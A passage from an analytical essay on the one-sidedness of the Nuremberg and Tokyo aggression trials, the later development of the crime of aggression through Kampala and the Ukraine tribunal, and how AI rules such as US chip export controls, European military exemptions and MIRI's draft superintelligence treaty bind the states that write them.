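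The judges also did not consider whether the British plan was lawful. The question was outside the charges, and the presiding judge, Geoffrey Lawrence, was British. Laying mines in a neutral country's waters and occupying its harbours might well have failed the *Caroline* test too.

### The Katyn killings

At Nuremberg, Soviet prosecutors included a charge in the indictment that the defendants had killed 11,000 Polish officers in the Katyn forest near Smolensk in September 1941. The German army had announced in 1943 that it had found mass graves of Polish officers there. The Soviet Union had captured the officers in 1939, but it blamed the Germans for their deaths.

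The Soviet prosecutors' main evidence that Germans had committed the Katyn massacre was a report by a Soviet state commission. Article 21 of the Charter told the judges to take notice of official Allied reports, and the Soviet side argued that this settled the matter. The judges disagreed and let Göring's lawyer, Otto Stahmer, call witnesses. On 1 and 2 July 1946, they heard three witnesses from each side. The commander of a German signals regiment that the Soviets had implicated denied that his men had carried out the killings. A Bulgarian doctor who had signed the German findings in 1943 disowned them.

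The judgment's section on murdered prisoners of war covers Hitler's order to kill captured commandos, the shooting of fifty British airmen who had escaped from a camp at Sagan, and the deliberate killing of Soviet prisoners. The judges did not mention Katyn. They convicted nobody of the killings there and did not say that the prosecutors had failed to prove the charge.

In 1990 the Soviet government admitted that its secret police had killed the officers. Documents released in 1992 showed that Stalin and his Politburo had ordered the killing of Polish prisoners in March 1940. Historians now estimate that about 22,000 people were killed at Katyn and several other places.

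The tribunal's silence on Katyn at least spared the defendants a false conviction, which a show trial would not have done. But even if Stahmer had persuaded every judge that the Germans were innocent of the massacre, the court could not have tried the killers, because they had not acted for the Axis. The tribunal probably never explained why the charge failed because doing so would have implicated the Soviet Union, which had a judge on the bench.

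### Admiral Nimitz's answers

Evidence of Allied conduct helped the defence most in the case of Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The prosecutors accused him of breaking the London Protocol of 1936, which forbade submarines to sink merchant ships before getting the people on board to safety. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, asked to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific.

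Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* reproduces Kranzbühler's explanation to the court. He wanted to prove that the American navy had read the treaty "in exactly the same way as the German Admiralty", and that the German campaign was therefore legal. Like Blakeney at Tokyo, he used the accusers' conduct as evidence of what the law meant. The judges let him send questions to Nimitz, who answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

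The judges did not accept that the German campaign was therefore legal. In the part of the judgment that PHDN, a French history website, reproduces, they held that the Protocol made no exception for war zones and that a captain who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship go. They found Dönitz guilty of violating the Protocol because he had ordered otherwise, but did not find it proved that he had ordered the killing of survivors. They sentenced him to ten years for his other crimes and did not count his breaches of submarine law, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

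It may have helped that the evidence came from an American admiral who had no reason to be ashamed of it. Many Allied naval officers disliked the case. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, condensed from a report by three American officers who attended the trial, treats the prosecution of military men as an anomaly.

The concession covered only war crimes. The judges also convicted Dönitz of waging aggressive war, and Nimitz's answers did not help him there. They relied on his sole charge of the submarine war and his orders to the U-boats supporting the invasion of Norway, in a part of the judgment also on PHDN. No defendant at either trial escaped a conviction for crimes against peace by pointing to an Allied war. When two navies fight the same way, a court has some evidence of how sailors understood the rules, but the Soviet attack on Finland was little evidence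 of whether Germany was entitled to attack Norway.

A developer accused under an AI safety rule might be able to use Kranzbühler's argument, although the comparison is an inference. Suppose a government penalised a foreign laboratory for releasing a model without certain tests. Proof that laboratories in the government's own country skip the same tests would be relevant to whether the tests were standard practice and how large a penalty was fair, although it would not make the release safe. The laboratory would need a hearing and some way of getting its rivals to answer questions.

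### The verdicts on crimes against peace

The Nuremberg prosecutors divided crimes against peace into a count of conspiracy and a count of planning and waging aggressive war. According to the United Nations review, the judges convicted 12 of the 22 defendants on at least one of these counts.

| Verdict at Nuremberg | Number | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of conspiracy and of aggressive war | 8 | Göring, Hess, Ribbentrop, Keitel, Rosenberg, Raeder, Jodl, Neurath |
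| Guilty of aggressive war only | 4 | Frick, Funk, Dönitz, Seyss-Inquart |
| Acquitted of both | 4 | Schacht, Sauckel, Papen, Speer |
| Acquitted of conspiracy, not charged with aggressive war | 6 | Kaltenbrunner, Frank, Streicher, Schirach, Fritzsche, Bormann |

The acquittals are some evidence that the judges did more than ratify the result of the war. They required proof that a man had known of Hitler's plans and taken a real part in them. Hjalmar Schacht had arranged the money for Germany's rearmament, but "rearmament of itself is not criminal", and the judges were not sure he had known what the weapons were for. Albert Speer ran arms production, but only after the wars had begun. These limits on the crime of aggressive war helped the defendants and would also have helped Allied ministers and manufacturers.

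The exclusion of Allied conduct matters most in the case of Hess, who was sentenced to life for crimes against peace alone and died in prison in 1987. Defenders of the trial cannot say of him, as they can of the men it hanged, that his atrocities would have condemned him under the old law anyway. The judges found that he had knowingly taken part in Germany's aggression against Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, and nobody has shown that they were wrong. But the Soviet Union had invaded Poland too, and its judge, Nikitchenko, dissented because he wanted Hess executed.

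At Tokyo the judges convicted 24 of the 25 remaining defendants of crimes against peace, 23 of them for conspiracy. The exception was General Iwane Matsui, whom they sentenced to death over the atrocities at Nanjing. The judges examined each man's part in each war. They found General Sadao Araki, for example, guilty of the conspiracy and of the war against China, but not of the later wars, because they saw no evidence that he took an active part in them. They also held that the prosecutors had not proved a war of aggression against Thailand, whose government had allied itself with Japan within weeks.

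The Japanese defence argued that Western embargoes had left the country no choice but to fight. According to the United Nations review, the majority called the embargoes an "entirely justifiable attempt" to turn Japan away from aggression it had already begun. The majority also found that Japan had signed its 1941 neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in bad faith. The Soviet Union had attacked Japan in August 1945, when the pact still had about eight months to run, but no Soviet official was tried for it.

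### Pal and Röling

Five of the eleven Tokyo judges wrote separate opinions. The best known is by Radhabinod Pal of India, who would have acquitted every defendant on every charge. He is rightly known as the great critic of victor's justice, though he accepted judges from the winning side, who he thought could be fair. He argued that the victors could set up a court but could not make new law for it, and that no law before the war had made aggression a crime. The Kellogg-Briand Pact could not have done so, since it left each state to judge its own self-defence.

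Pal also distrusted a law against conquest made by countries that still held colonies they had conquered. He wrote that the nearest thing in the Pacific war to the Nazi leaders' orders was the decision to use the atomic bomb. He called the evidence of Japanese atrocities "overwhelming", but he did not think it proved the defendants' guilt.

The majority at Tokyo adopted the Nuremberg reasoning on the Pact, and the Nuremberg ruling on Norway is the natural reply to Pal's point about self-defence. Defenders of the trial can answer his point about colonies as Stimson answered similar complaints, by saying that Britain's conquest of India does not excuse Japan's conquest of Manchuria. But Pal denied that aggression was already a crime, and like Blakeney he offered the accusers' conduct partly as evidence that states had never agreed to make it one.

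Bert Röling, the Dutch judge, took a position between Pal and the majority. He agreed with Pal that starting a war had not been a crime in the ordinary sense, but he thought victors could lock up people who endangered the peace, as the powers of Europe had done with Napoleon. He therefore thought nobody should hang for crimes against peace alone. The American judges in the Weizsäcker case instead cited Napoleon's exile as proof that states had long accepted punishing rulers who start wars.

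Röling would have acquitted five defendants, including Koki Hirota, a former prime minister whom the majority sentenced to death. He also thought the bench should have included judges from neutral countries and from Japan. The Japanese judges would always have been in the minority, but they could have explained the Japanese government to colleagues who did not know how it worked.

Jackson gave the usual defense of victors judging the defeated in his opening speech at Nuremberg. The war had left few real neutrals, he said, and when the Allies let Germany try its own suspects after the First World War, very little came of it. These reasons explain why the victors kept control, but not why they couldn't have given one of the eleven seats on the Tokyo tribunal to a Swiss or Japanese judge.

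### Bernard and the missing emperor

The French judge, Henri Bernard, accepted that aggressive war was a crime and thought it always had been. But he objected that the judges had not properly deliberated together and that the prosecutors had left out Emperor Hirohito, whom he considered the war's principal author. Compared with Hirohito, Bernard wrote, the defendants "could only be considered as accomplices". He concluded that a verdict reached through a defective procedure could not be valid.

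The American government had decided not to try Emperor Hirohito because it wanted his help in governing Japan. In January 1946 MacArthur told Washington that he had found no firm evidence against the emperor, and that a prosecution might force him to ask for a million troops. The prosecutors neither charged the emperor nor called him as a witness, and the occupation authorities let the defendants coordinate their stories to protect him. When Hideki Tojo, the wartime prime minister, testified in December 1947 that no Japanese would act against the emperor's will, the staff of chief prosecutor Joseph Keenan arranged for him to correct himself. A week later Tojo said that the emperor had agreed to the war reluctantly.

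Hirohito's exemption differed from the other gaps because he belonged to the defeated side and nothing in the Tokyo Charter protected him. The United States chose not to enforce the rule against him because it found him useful. It also granted immunity to the scientists of Unit 731, who had experimented on prisoners to develop germ weapons, in exchange for their data.

The usual reply applies here too, since an accomplice to a robbery cannot demand his freedom because the police let the ringleader go. Bernard's argument does not really answer this reply, except where the emperor's testimony might have changed the account of what a particular defendant had done.

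Webb also held the emperor responsible. He rejected the claim that Hirohito had to follow his ministers' advice, and he did not think a ruler could excuse an aggressive war by saying that refusal would have endangered his life. Webb joined in the convictions but thought the emperor's immunity should count in sentencing, much as Nimitz's answers had counted for Dönitz. The majority still sentenced seven men to death.

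## Whether the prohibition later reached the states that wrote it

A defender of the trials can admit that they were one-sided and still think they were worth holding. Nobody could have put Stalin on trial in 1945. But defenders argue that someone had to apply the law for the first time, and that once it existed it would bind the victors too.

In his opening speech at Nuremberg on 21 November 1945, printed as *Opening Address for the United States* (Jackson, 1946), Jackson told the judges that this law, though "first applied against German aggressors", would be useful only if it also condemned aggression by other nations, "including those which sit here now in judgment". He had argued for the same principle in London, where he could refuse to sign a text he disliked, but only later governments could keep the promise he made at Nuremberg.

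Since then, states have gradually accepted that a leader of any country can commit the crime, but they have been far more reluctant to let a court try the leaders of the countries that wrote the prohibition.

### From the judgment to a definition

In December 1946, ten weeks after the Nuremberg judgment, the United Nations General Assembly unanimously affirmed the legal principles in the judgment and the tribunal's charter. Assembly resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, but lawyers often treat a unanimous one as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they are legally required to. Much of the argument that aggression is now a crime under customary law starts from this vote.

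The San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the UN Charter, considered treating aggressive war as a crime but quietly dropped the idea, according to *At the Crossroads of Law and Licence* (Levshin, 2014). The Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with exceptions such as self-defence, but sets no penalty for the people who order it.

The Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, to write out the principles it had affirmed. In 1950 the Commission produced seven Nuremberg Principles. They make any person who commits an international crime liable to punishment, deny heads of state a defence based on their office, and repeat the 1945 definition of crimes against peace almost word for word. They do not mention the Axis, because the Commission left out the Charter's separate sentence on whom the court could try. But the Commission said its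 job was to formulate the principles, not to judge whether they were law, and the Assembly only invited governments to comment on them.

In 1954 the Assembly shelved its plans for an international criminal code and a permanent criminal court until states could agree on a definition of aggression, which took another twenty years. The definition it adopted in December 1974 covers invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. It treats the first use of force as initial evidence of aggression and allows no political, economic or military excuse. Most of this was in the draft that Jackson proposed in July 1945 and Nikitchenko resisted.

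The 1974 text describes a war of aggression as a crime against international peace, but it provides for no court or punishment. Its main purpose was to guide the UN Security Council in deciding whether a state had committed aggression. The Council could ignore the guidance, and the text expressly allows it to conclude that a state that struck first was not the aggressor. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto the Council's decisions, and all but China wrote the Nuremberg Charter, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor.

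### The Kampala amendments

The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague, opened in 2002 under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. The treaty listed aggression alongside genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but the Court could not hear aggression cases until its members agreed on a definition and the conditions for applying it. They did so at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010.

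The Kampala definition uses the 1974 list of acts and does not name or exempt any country. It covers only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, and only acts whose character, gravity and scale make them a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter.

The members disagreed much more about whom the Court could try. The permanent members of the Security Council wanted every aggression case to require the Council's approval. They lost that argument but won several other limits. According to the Nuremberg Academy, a foundation that promotes the trial's legal principles, the Court could not try aggression cases before 2017, and then only after at least 30 ratifications and another vote. The members held that vote in December 2017, and the Court's power over aggression began in July 2018.

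For crimes other than aggression, the Court can usually act if the suspect is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. Article 15 bis of the amended treaty sets narrower rules for aggression. Paragraph 4 lets a member opt out by filing a declaration. Paragraph 5 bars the Court from trying a non-member's nationals for aggression, and from trying anyone for aggression committed on a non-member's territory. When the members activated the jurisdiction in 2017, they also confirmed, as Britain and France had wanted, that it would not cover members that had not ratified the amendments. Some lawyers think that decision contradicts the treaty's text.

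These limits do not apply if the Security Council refers a situation to the Court. A referral needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. The UN Charter makes a country abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but that rule does not cover referrals. A permanent member that invades its neighbour can therefore veto a referral to protect its own leaders. It can also veto one to protect an ally.

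Russia and the United States are not members of the International Criminal Court. Britain and France are, but neither had ratified the amendments on the crime of aggression when the members reviewed them in 2025. These four countries wrote the Nuremberg Charter, and the Court cannot try a leader for aggression from any of them unless that leader's country ratifies or does not veto a Security Council referral.

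### The same invasion by a member and by a non-member

Suppose that Arcadia sends its army into neighbouring Ruritania and annexes a province. Ruritania belongs to the Court and has ratified the Kampala amendments.

If Arcadia has also ratified them and has not opted out, Ruritania can ask the Court's prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor first checks whether the Security Council has found that Arcadia committed aggression. If the Council makes no such finding within six months, the Court's judges can authorise an investigation, and the prosecutor can then seek a warrant for Arcadia's president. The Council could still pause the case for a year at a time, but only by a resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

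If Arcadia had never joined the Court, paragraph 5 would bar the aggression charge on the same facts. The prosecutor could not charge Arcadia's president with ordering the invasion, but she could still charge him with ordering the shelling of a Ruritanian hospital, because that would be a war crime on a member's territory.

| Invader | Country attacked | Can the Court try the invader's leaders for aggression without the Security Council? | Can it try them for war crimes? |
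|---|---|---|---|
| Member that has ratified | Member that has ratified | Yes, unless the invader opted out | Yes |
| Member that has not ratified | Member that has ratified | No | Yes |
| Non-member | Member that has ratified | No | Yes |
| Member that has ratified | Non-member | No | Yes |

The last row makes the arrangement fairer than it first looks, because a country that stays outside the Court gives up the Court's protection as well as its supervision. But a country with nuclear weapons and a veto hardly needs that protection.

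Like the 1945 Charter, the ICC's statute defines aggression in general terms but limits whom the court can try. The Nuremberg court could try only the enemy. Without a referral from the UN Security Council, the ICC can try leaders for aggression only if their countries have accepted its jurisdiction over that crime. Countries that rarely send their armies abroad give up less by accepting it.

### The 2025 review

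The members had agreed at Kampala to review the amendments seven years after the jurisdiction began, and they met in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had proposed replacing paragraphs 4 and 5. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) reprints their text, under which the Court could act if either the country attacked or the suspect's country had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. Ruritania's ratification would then be enough to expose Arcadia's president to prosecution.

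France, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand led the opposition, according to *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* by the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups that favoured the change. The opponents wanted to return to the question once two-thirds of the members (84 of 125) had ratified the Kampala amendments, or after seven years if that came sooner. Only 49 had ratified. They said that there was no consensus, that the members had had too little time, and that some countries would have to change their own laws.

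Some members also argued that the existing terms were a balance that everyone had agreed at Kampala and confirmed in 2017. This argument seems serious, because governments had relied on those terms when deciding whether to ratify. The opponents may also have worried about the Court's safety. The United States had imposed sanctions on its prosecutor in February 2025 and on four of its judges in June. At the session, the American observer threatened further action unless the Court dropped its cases against the United States and Israel. A British official could have opposed the amendment to protect the Court from Washington or to protect British ministers from the Court, and it is hard to tell from the outside which motive mattered more.

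The members adopted a compromise by consensus. It committed them to "the aim of strengthening" the Court's jurisdiction over aggression and scheduled a short meeting in 2027 and a special session in 2029. They also recorded that the Court had never opened an investigation into aggression. *Outcome of the Special Session*, published by GIPA, an advocacy group that works against aggression, calls the result a huge disappointment to the majority of members present, who had supported the amendment.

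The pressure on the Court has grown since then. According to van den Berg's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026), the United States announced sanctions against the Court in October 2026 in a dispute over whether it can try nationals of non-members, including American troops. On 19 November, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. In the official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they called state consent and the immunities of state officials "of paramount importance" and agreed that the Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". The declaration does not mention aggression or the war in Ukraine, although the leaders discussed the war, according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against 'abusing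 its jurisdiction'* (2026). Putin has been under an ICC arrest warrant since 2023.

In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to a Charter under which a defendant's position, even as head of state, would not free him from responsibility. A lawyer can reconcile the two texts, since immunity may delay a trial without removing responsibility. But a president who stays in office for life may never face that trial.

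### The tribunal for Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 closely matches the second version of the Arcadia example. The Court can prosecute Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, but *Realities of War, Ideals of Law* (Manke, 2026) explains that it cannot prosecute them for aggression, because Russia is not a member and can veto a referral. Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, therefore agreed in 2025 to set up a separate tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. It would try only the most senior political and military leaders.

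*A Significant Precedent* (Schophaus, 2026) treats delegation as the tribunal's legal basis. A state can normally prosecute crimes committed on its own territory, and on this reading Ukraine is lending that power to an international court. The judges' authority would therefore come from the country that was attacked and would not depend on Russia's surrender, whereas the Nuremberg court's authority had depended on Germany's surrender.

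The tribunal would be the first international court since the 1940s to try anyone for the crime, and the first able to try the leaders of a country that had supplied judges and prosecutors at Nuremberg. It therefore comes closer to keeping Jackson's promise than anything before it. But its statute bars it from trying a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister unless his own state waives his immunity, which protects Putin while he is in office. It can try some defendants in their absence, but a conviction would not put them in prison.

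The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression had not begun work by late 2026. Anderson (2026) reported in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"* that 36 states and the European Union had created it in May and still had many questions to settle. Ukraine's parliament voted on 25 November to join the committee that will manage it. The news site h.ua reported in *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026) that Ukraine was the tenth country to finish its domestic procedures, out of at least 16 needed. An expert cited in the news agency Укрінформ's *Спецтрибунал щодо агресії РФ може розпочати роботу наприкінці 2027 року* expected a skeleton version to open in late 2027 or early 2028, if the ratifications and money arrive.

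Like the Nuremberg court, the tribunal also has one-sided jurisdiction. It can hear cases only about aggression against Ukraine. Nobody set up a similar court after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, and several of the governments that most want this one have not tried to create a court that could judge their allies. Stimson's reply about the sins of others answers a Russian general's objection as well as it answered a German's, but it does not answer an Iraqi who asks why there was no tribunal for the invasion of Iraq.

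Claus Kreß, a law professor at Cologne, has proposed dealing with both problems together. According to the German science news service idw, he told a conference in Lviv that a tribunal for Ukraine should rest on a treaty between Ukraine and the United Nations, and that states should also widen the ICC's powers. The tribunal would deal with the war in Ukraine, and the ICC's wider powers would cover later wars. So far, governments have made more progress on the tribunal.

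### Trials since the 1940s

No international court has tried a leader for aggression since the trials that followed the Second World War. The judges at Nuremberg and Tokyo convicted 36 men of crimes against peace. In the later American trials at Nuremberg, prosecutors charged 66 people with these crimes, and only three convictions survived. The Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939, but no Soviet leader stood trial for that war. Finland had to try eight of its own wartime leaders for their part in the second war between the two countries, and all eight were eventually convicted.

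There seem to have been enough later cases to test whether the prohibition applied to the states that wrote it. In 1956 the General Assembly called for a ceasefire when Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, and told the Soviet Union to stop its intervention in Hungary. In 1983 it deplored the American invasion of Grenada as a flagrant violation of international law. Within 40 years of the signing of the Nuremberg Charter, the Assembly had criticized all four states that wrote it for using force, but none of their leaders went before a court.

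Even a defeated and captured leader could avoid a charge of aggression. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. An Iraqi court sentenced him to death for killing Iraqi villagers, and he was hanged in 2006, but the court never tried him for either invasion. The tribunals that the Security Council created in the 1990s for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had no jurisdiction over aggression.

National courts have done slightly more. In 2019 a court in Kyiv tried Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's former president, in his absence and convicted him of treason and of complicity in Russia's aggressive war. Britain helped write the prohibition, but its judges have said that they have no power to apply it. In 2006 protesters who had broken into a military base argued that they had been trying to prevent a crime of aggression against Iraq. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that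 aggression was a crime under customary international law but held that it was not a crime in English law unless Parliament made it one. In 2017 the High Court followed that ruling when it stopped an Iraqi general from privately prosecuting Tony Blair, who had been prime minister during the invasion.

### Did the rule work without trials?

On one reading of this history, the definition became general but the jurisdiction did not. Levshin argues that the crime originated in 1945 but became a complete international norm only in 2010, and had no measurable influence on states' conduct in between. He also thinks the Charter's wording showed that its drafters did not intend a general rule. That is a little unfair to Jackson, but Levshin's point about conduct does not depend on it.

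The prohibition may have changed how states behave even where no one went to prison for breaking it. Governments that invade their neighbours now nearly always claim to be defending themselves or someone else, and few openly claim a right of conquest. Conquest also became much rarer after 1945. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro attribute much of that decline to the outlawing of war, beginning with the Kellogg-Briand Pact.

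Other causes, such as nuclear weapons and American alliances, could explain the same decline. Even if law caused it, the cause may have been the Pact and the UN Charter rather than the trials. Both forbid states to go to war, and a country can obey them without believing that its ministers might be tried. To credit the trials, a defender would need evidence that leaders held back because they feared a criminal charge.

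There is some evidence from Britain in 2003, but it is mixed. Before the invasion of Iraq, Peter Goldsmith, the Attorney General, warned Blair that someone might attempt a prosecution for aggression, although he thought the possibility remote. The head of the armed forces asked for a clear assurance that the war was legal. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior Foreign Office lawyer, resigned and described an unlawful use of force on that scale as the crime of aggression. The prohibition clearly mattered to these people, but it did not stop Britain from invading.

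In the same speech as his promise, Jackson said that leaders start wars because they expect to win, so a punishment they would suffer only if they lost would probably not deter them. He hoped that the United Nations would make sure that anyone who started a war lost it. The veto prevents the Security Council from doing that when one of its permanent members starts the war.

In *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment*, a speech given in the original courtroom on 7 October, Kreß (2026) defended the 1945 breakthrough but admitted that it had required a selective trial. He said there had been ample reason to charge Stalin and his closest collaborators over Poland, the Baltic states and Finland, but that doing so was politically impossible. In his account, Jackson could not apply the principle fairly at the time, so he stated it as clearly as he could for others to develop.

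Kreß also pointed out that Britain and France had tried to make aggression a crime after the First World War, and that the American government had stopped them. In 1945 the Americans pushed to make it a crime, and the French doubted that such a crime existed. By 2025 Britain and France were leading the resistance to a wider jurisdiction, and the United States was threatening the Court. Each government has both supported and obstructed making aggression a crime, which suggests that its support depended at least partly on whose leaders were likely to be charged.

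The first reading therefore fits the evidence better. Jackson's promise gave later lawyers a definition they could use against anyone, and Ukraine's supporters are now using a later version of it. But he left who could be tried to be settled in future negotiations, where the most powerful governments had a veto and good reasons to use it.

A government may defend an AI safety rule aimed at its rivals by saying that the rule will later cover everyone. The aggression cases suggest asking who would have to agree to that extension. This is an inference from those cases, and an AI rule might do better if its drafters set the date of the extension and the inspectors' powers in advance. A promise to extend the rule later would leave the decision with the government that had the most to lose from the extension.

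## How AI rules between states treat the states that write them

Few of the AI rules that states have written or proposed include even a promise to cover those same states later. No treaty limits how capable a model a country may build, and no international court could enforce such a limit. Governments have instead passed their own laws, drafted a convention with wide exemptions, and made promises to each other at summits. Most ideas for restraining every country equally are still proposals.

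### American chip export controls

The clearest one-sided rule is the American restriction on exporting advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department introduced it in October 2022 and has rewritten it several times, but its basic form has stayed the same. It defines a class of chips and requires a licence to export them to certain places.

The department describes the chips in neutral terms. It scores each chip for "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations the chip can carry out per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The controls cover any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some smaller ones that are powerful for their size. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used to train their models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

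The rule is one-sided in how it treats destinations. A data centre in Texas can buy thousands of H100s without a licence, but an exporter needs one to send a single H100 to China, which is on the department's lists of restricted countries along with Russia, Iran and others. A Chinese company can't get round this by having the chips delivered to Malaysia, because the controls also cover buyers "headquartered in" Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. The controls also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can stop a factory in Taiwan from filling a Chinese order.

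Like the export controls, the Soviet draft of July 1945 named its target. But the draft made it a crime to wage a certain kind of war, whereas the controls don't prohibit anyone from building dangerous AI. A Chinese laboratory that trains an enormous model on chips it already owns breaks no American export rule, and neither does an American laboratory that does the same. Only the people who ship the chips can go to prison. If the danger lies in training very powerful models, the controls only make that training harder for one side.

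Defenders can reply that no country owes another its best chips, and that refusing to sell something needs much less justification than hanging a man. This seems right for chips made in America, but it is less convincing when the factory is in Taiwan and the buyer is in China.

It is also debatable how far these controls are safety rules. In 2022 the department justified them mainly by China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that a government can steer AI by controlling the chips it runs on. An Anthropic policy paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 defends the controls as a way to protect democracies' lead over China in computing power.

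The American government has also treated the chips as something to bargain with. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The department began reviewing such sales case by case the next month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the government tightened its restrictions again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. The government would probably not have offered to allow the sales for a share of the revenue if it believed Chinese access to these chips was a grave danger.

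The controls are unilateral laws, though people often discuss them alongside international agreements on AI. China never consented to them, and the United States has no obligations to China under them and can change them without asking anybody. The London agreement of 1945 was also made without Germany's consent, but it was a treaty that committed four governments to a common definition of a crime.

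China does something similar with the goods it dominates. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Each country now has a one-sided rule that hurts the other. This may give both a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't amount to a reciprocal rule, because neither has accepted a duty that it also places on the other.

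### Military exemptions in two European texts

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats foreign and European companies alike. It applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the Union, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Most of the largest developers are American or Chinese, so the rules for the most capable models apply mostly to foreign companies, but the wording does not exempt European companies that build such models.

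Article 2 of the EU AI Act is one-sided because it exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Suppose a company sells a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage. The Act does not apply if the company sells it only to an army, but it does apply if a police force later buys the program to watch a motorway, because policing is not national security. The Act would also not apply to a model that a defence ministry built solely for its own forces, even if that model were more dangerous than anything on the market.

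The drafters had legal reasons for this. Under the Union's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. They also wrote in the preamble that public international law was "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This second argument is weaker because states have not agreed on any such law for AI weapons.

The Council of Europe opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention commits governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but its third article contains two exemptions. The defence exemption is complete: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This was to be expected, because the Council's founding statute has excluded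 defence from its work since 1949.

The national security exemption is looser. A government "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that used AI to sort intercepted phone calls would remain bound by existing human rights treaties, but not by the convention's new duties.

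Both texts differ considerably from the Nuremberg Charter because they spare the rivals of the governments that wrote them as well as those governments. The AI Act's exemption covers the armies of China and Russia as fully as those of France and Germany, and every government that joins the convention gets the same exemptions. These exemptions leave less protection for people whom an army or intelligence service watches or targets, including the governments' own citizens.

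These exemptions are closer to Britain's reserved regions under the Kellogg-Briand Pact. In both cases, a government made a general promise but excluded the subject on which it least wanted to be restrained.

### A draft treaty for everyone, with penalties for staying out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has proposed a much stricter rule that would bind the country its researchers live in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop any country from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The ban would last until someone knew how to build such AI safely, potentially for decades.

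The treaty's main limit is on the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would be illegal. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would need approval and monitoring. Below that, anyone could train freely. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, so the treaty would ban anyone from training another model on that scale.

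The treaty would support its limit on training by also banning groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed on 16-bit numbers perform roughly 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could reach the lower threshold, above which training must be monitored, in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper one, above which training is banned. Better training methods could make even a smaller run dangerous, so the draft would also restrict research on those methods.

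These limits apply to American and Chinese laboratories as much as to any others. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that the political will for it does not exist. The treaty is one of the few proposals that would clearly pass Jackson's test, because it would subject the strongest country to the rule it wants others to obey.

The draft divides decision-making power less equally. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other states with significant power might join later. The drafters wanted few members so that the council could update the rules quickly as AI changes. This is a good practical reason, but a country such as Kenya would promise to obey thresholds that other governments could change. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have a similar advantage.

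The members would deny AI chips and the materials for making them to countries that refuse to join, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, they would disrupt those countries' work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by Washington and Beijing could persuade nearly every other developer to join or "sufficiently suppress other AI development".

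They justify this by arguing that a partial halt would not work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and if only the United States and China paused, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Anyone who believes that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everybody will find it hard to let one government opt out. But to someone who doubts that danger, the policy will look like two great powers threatening countries that have broken no promise.

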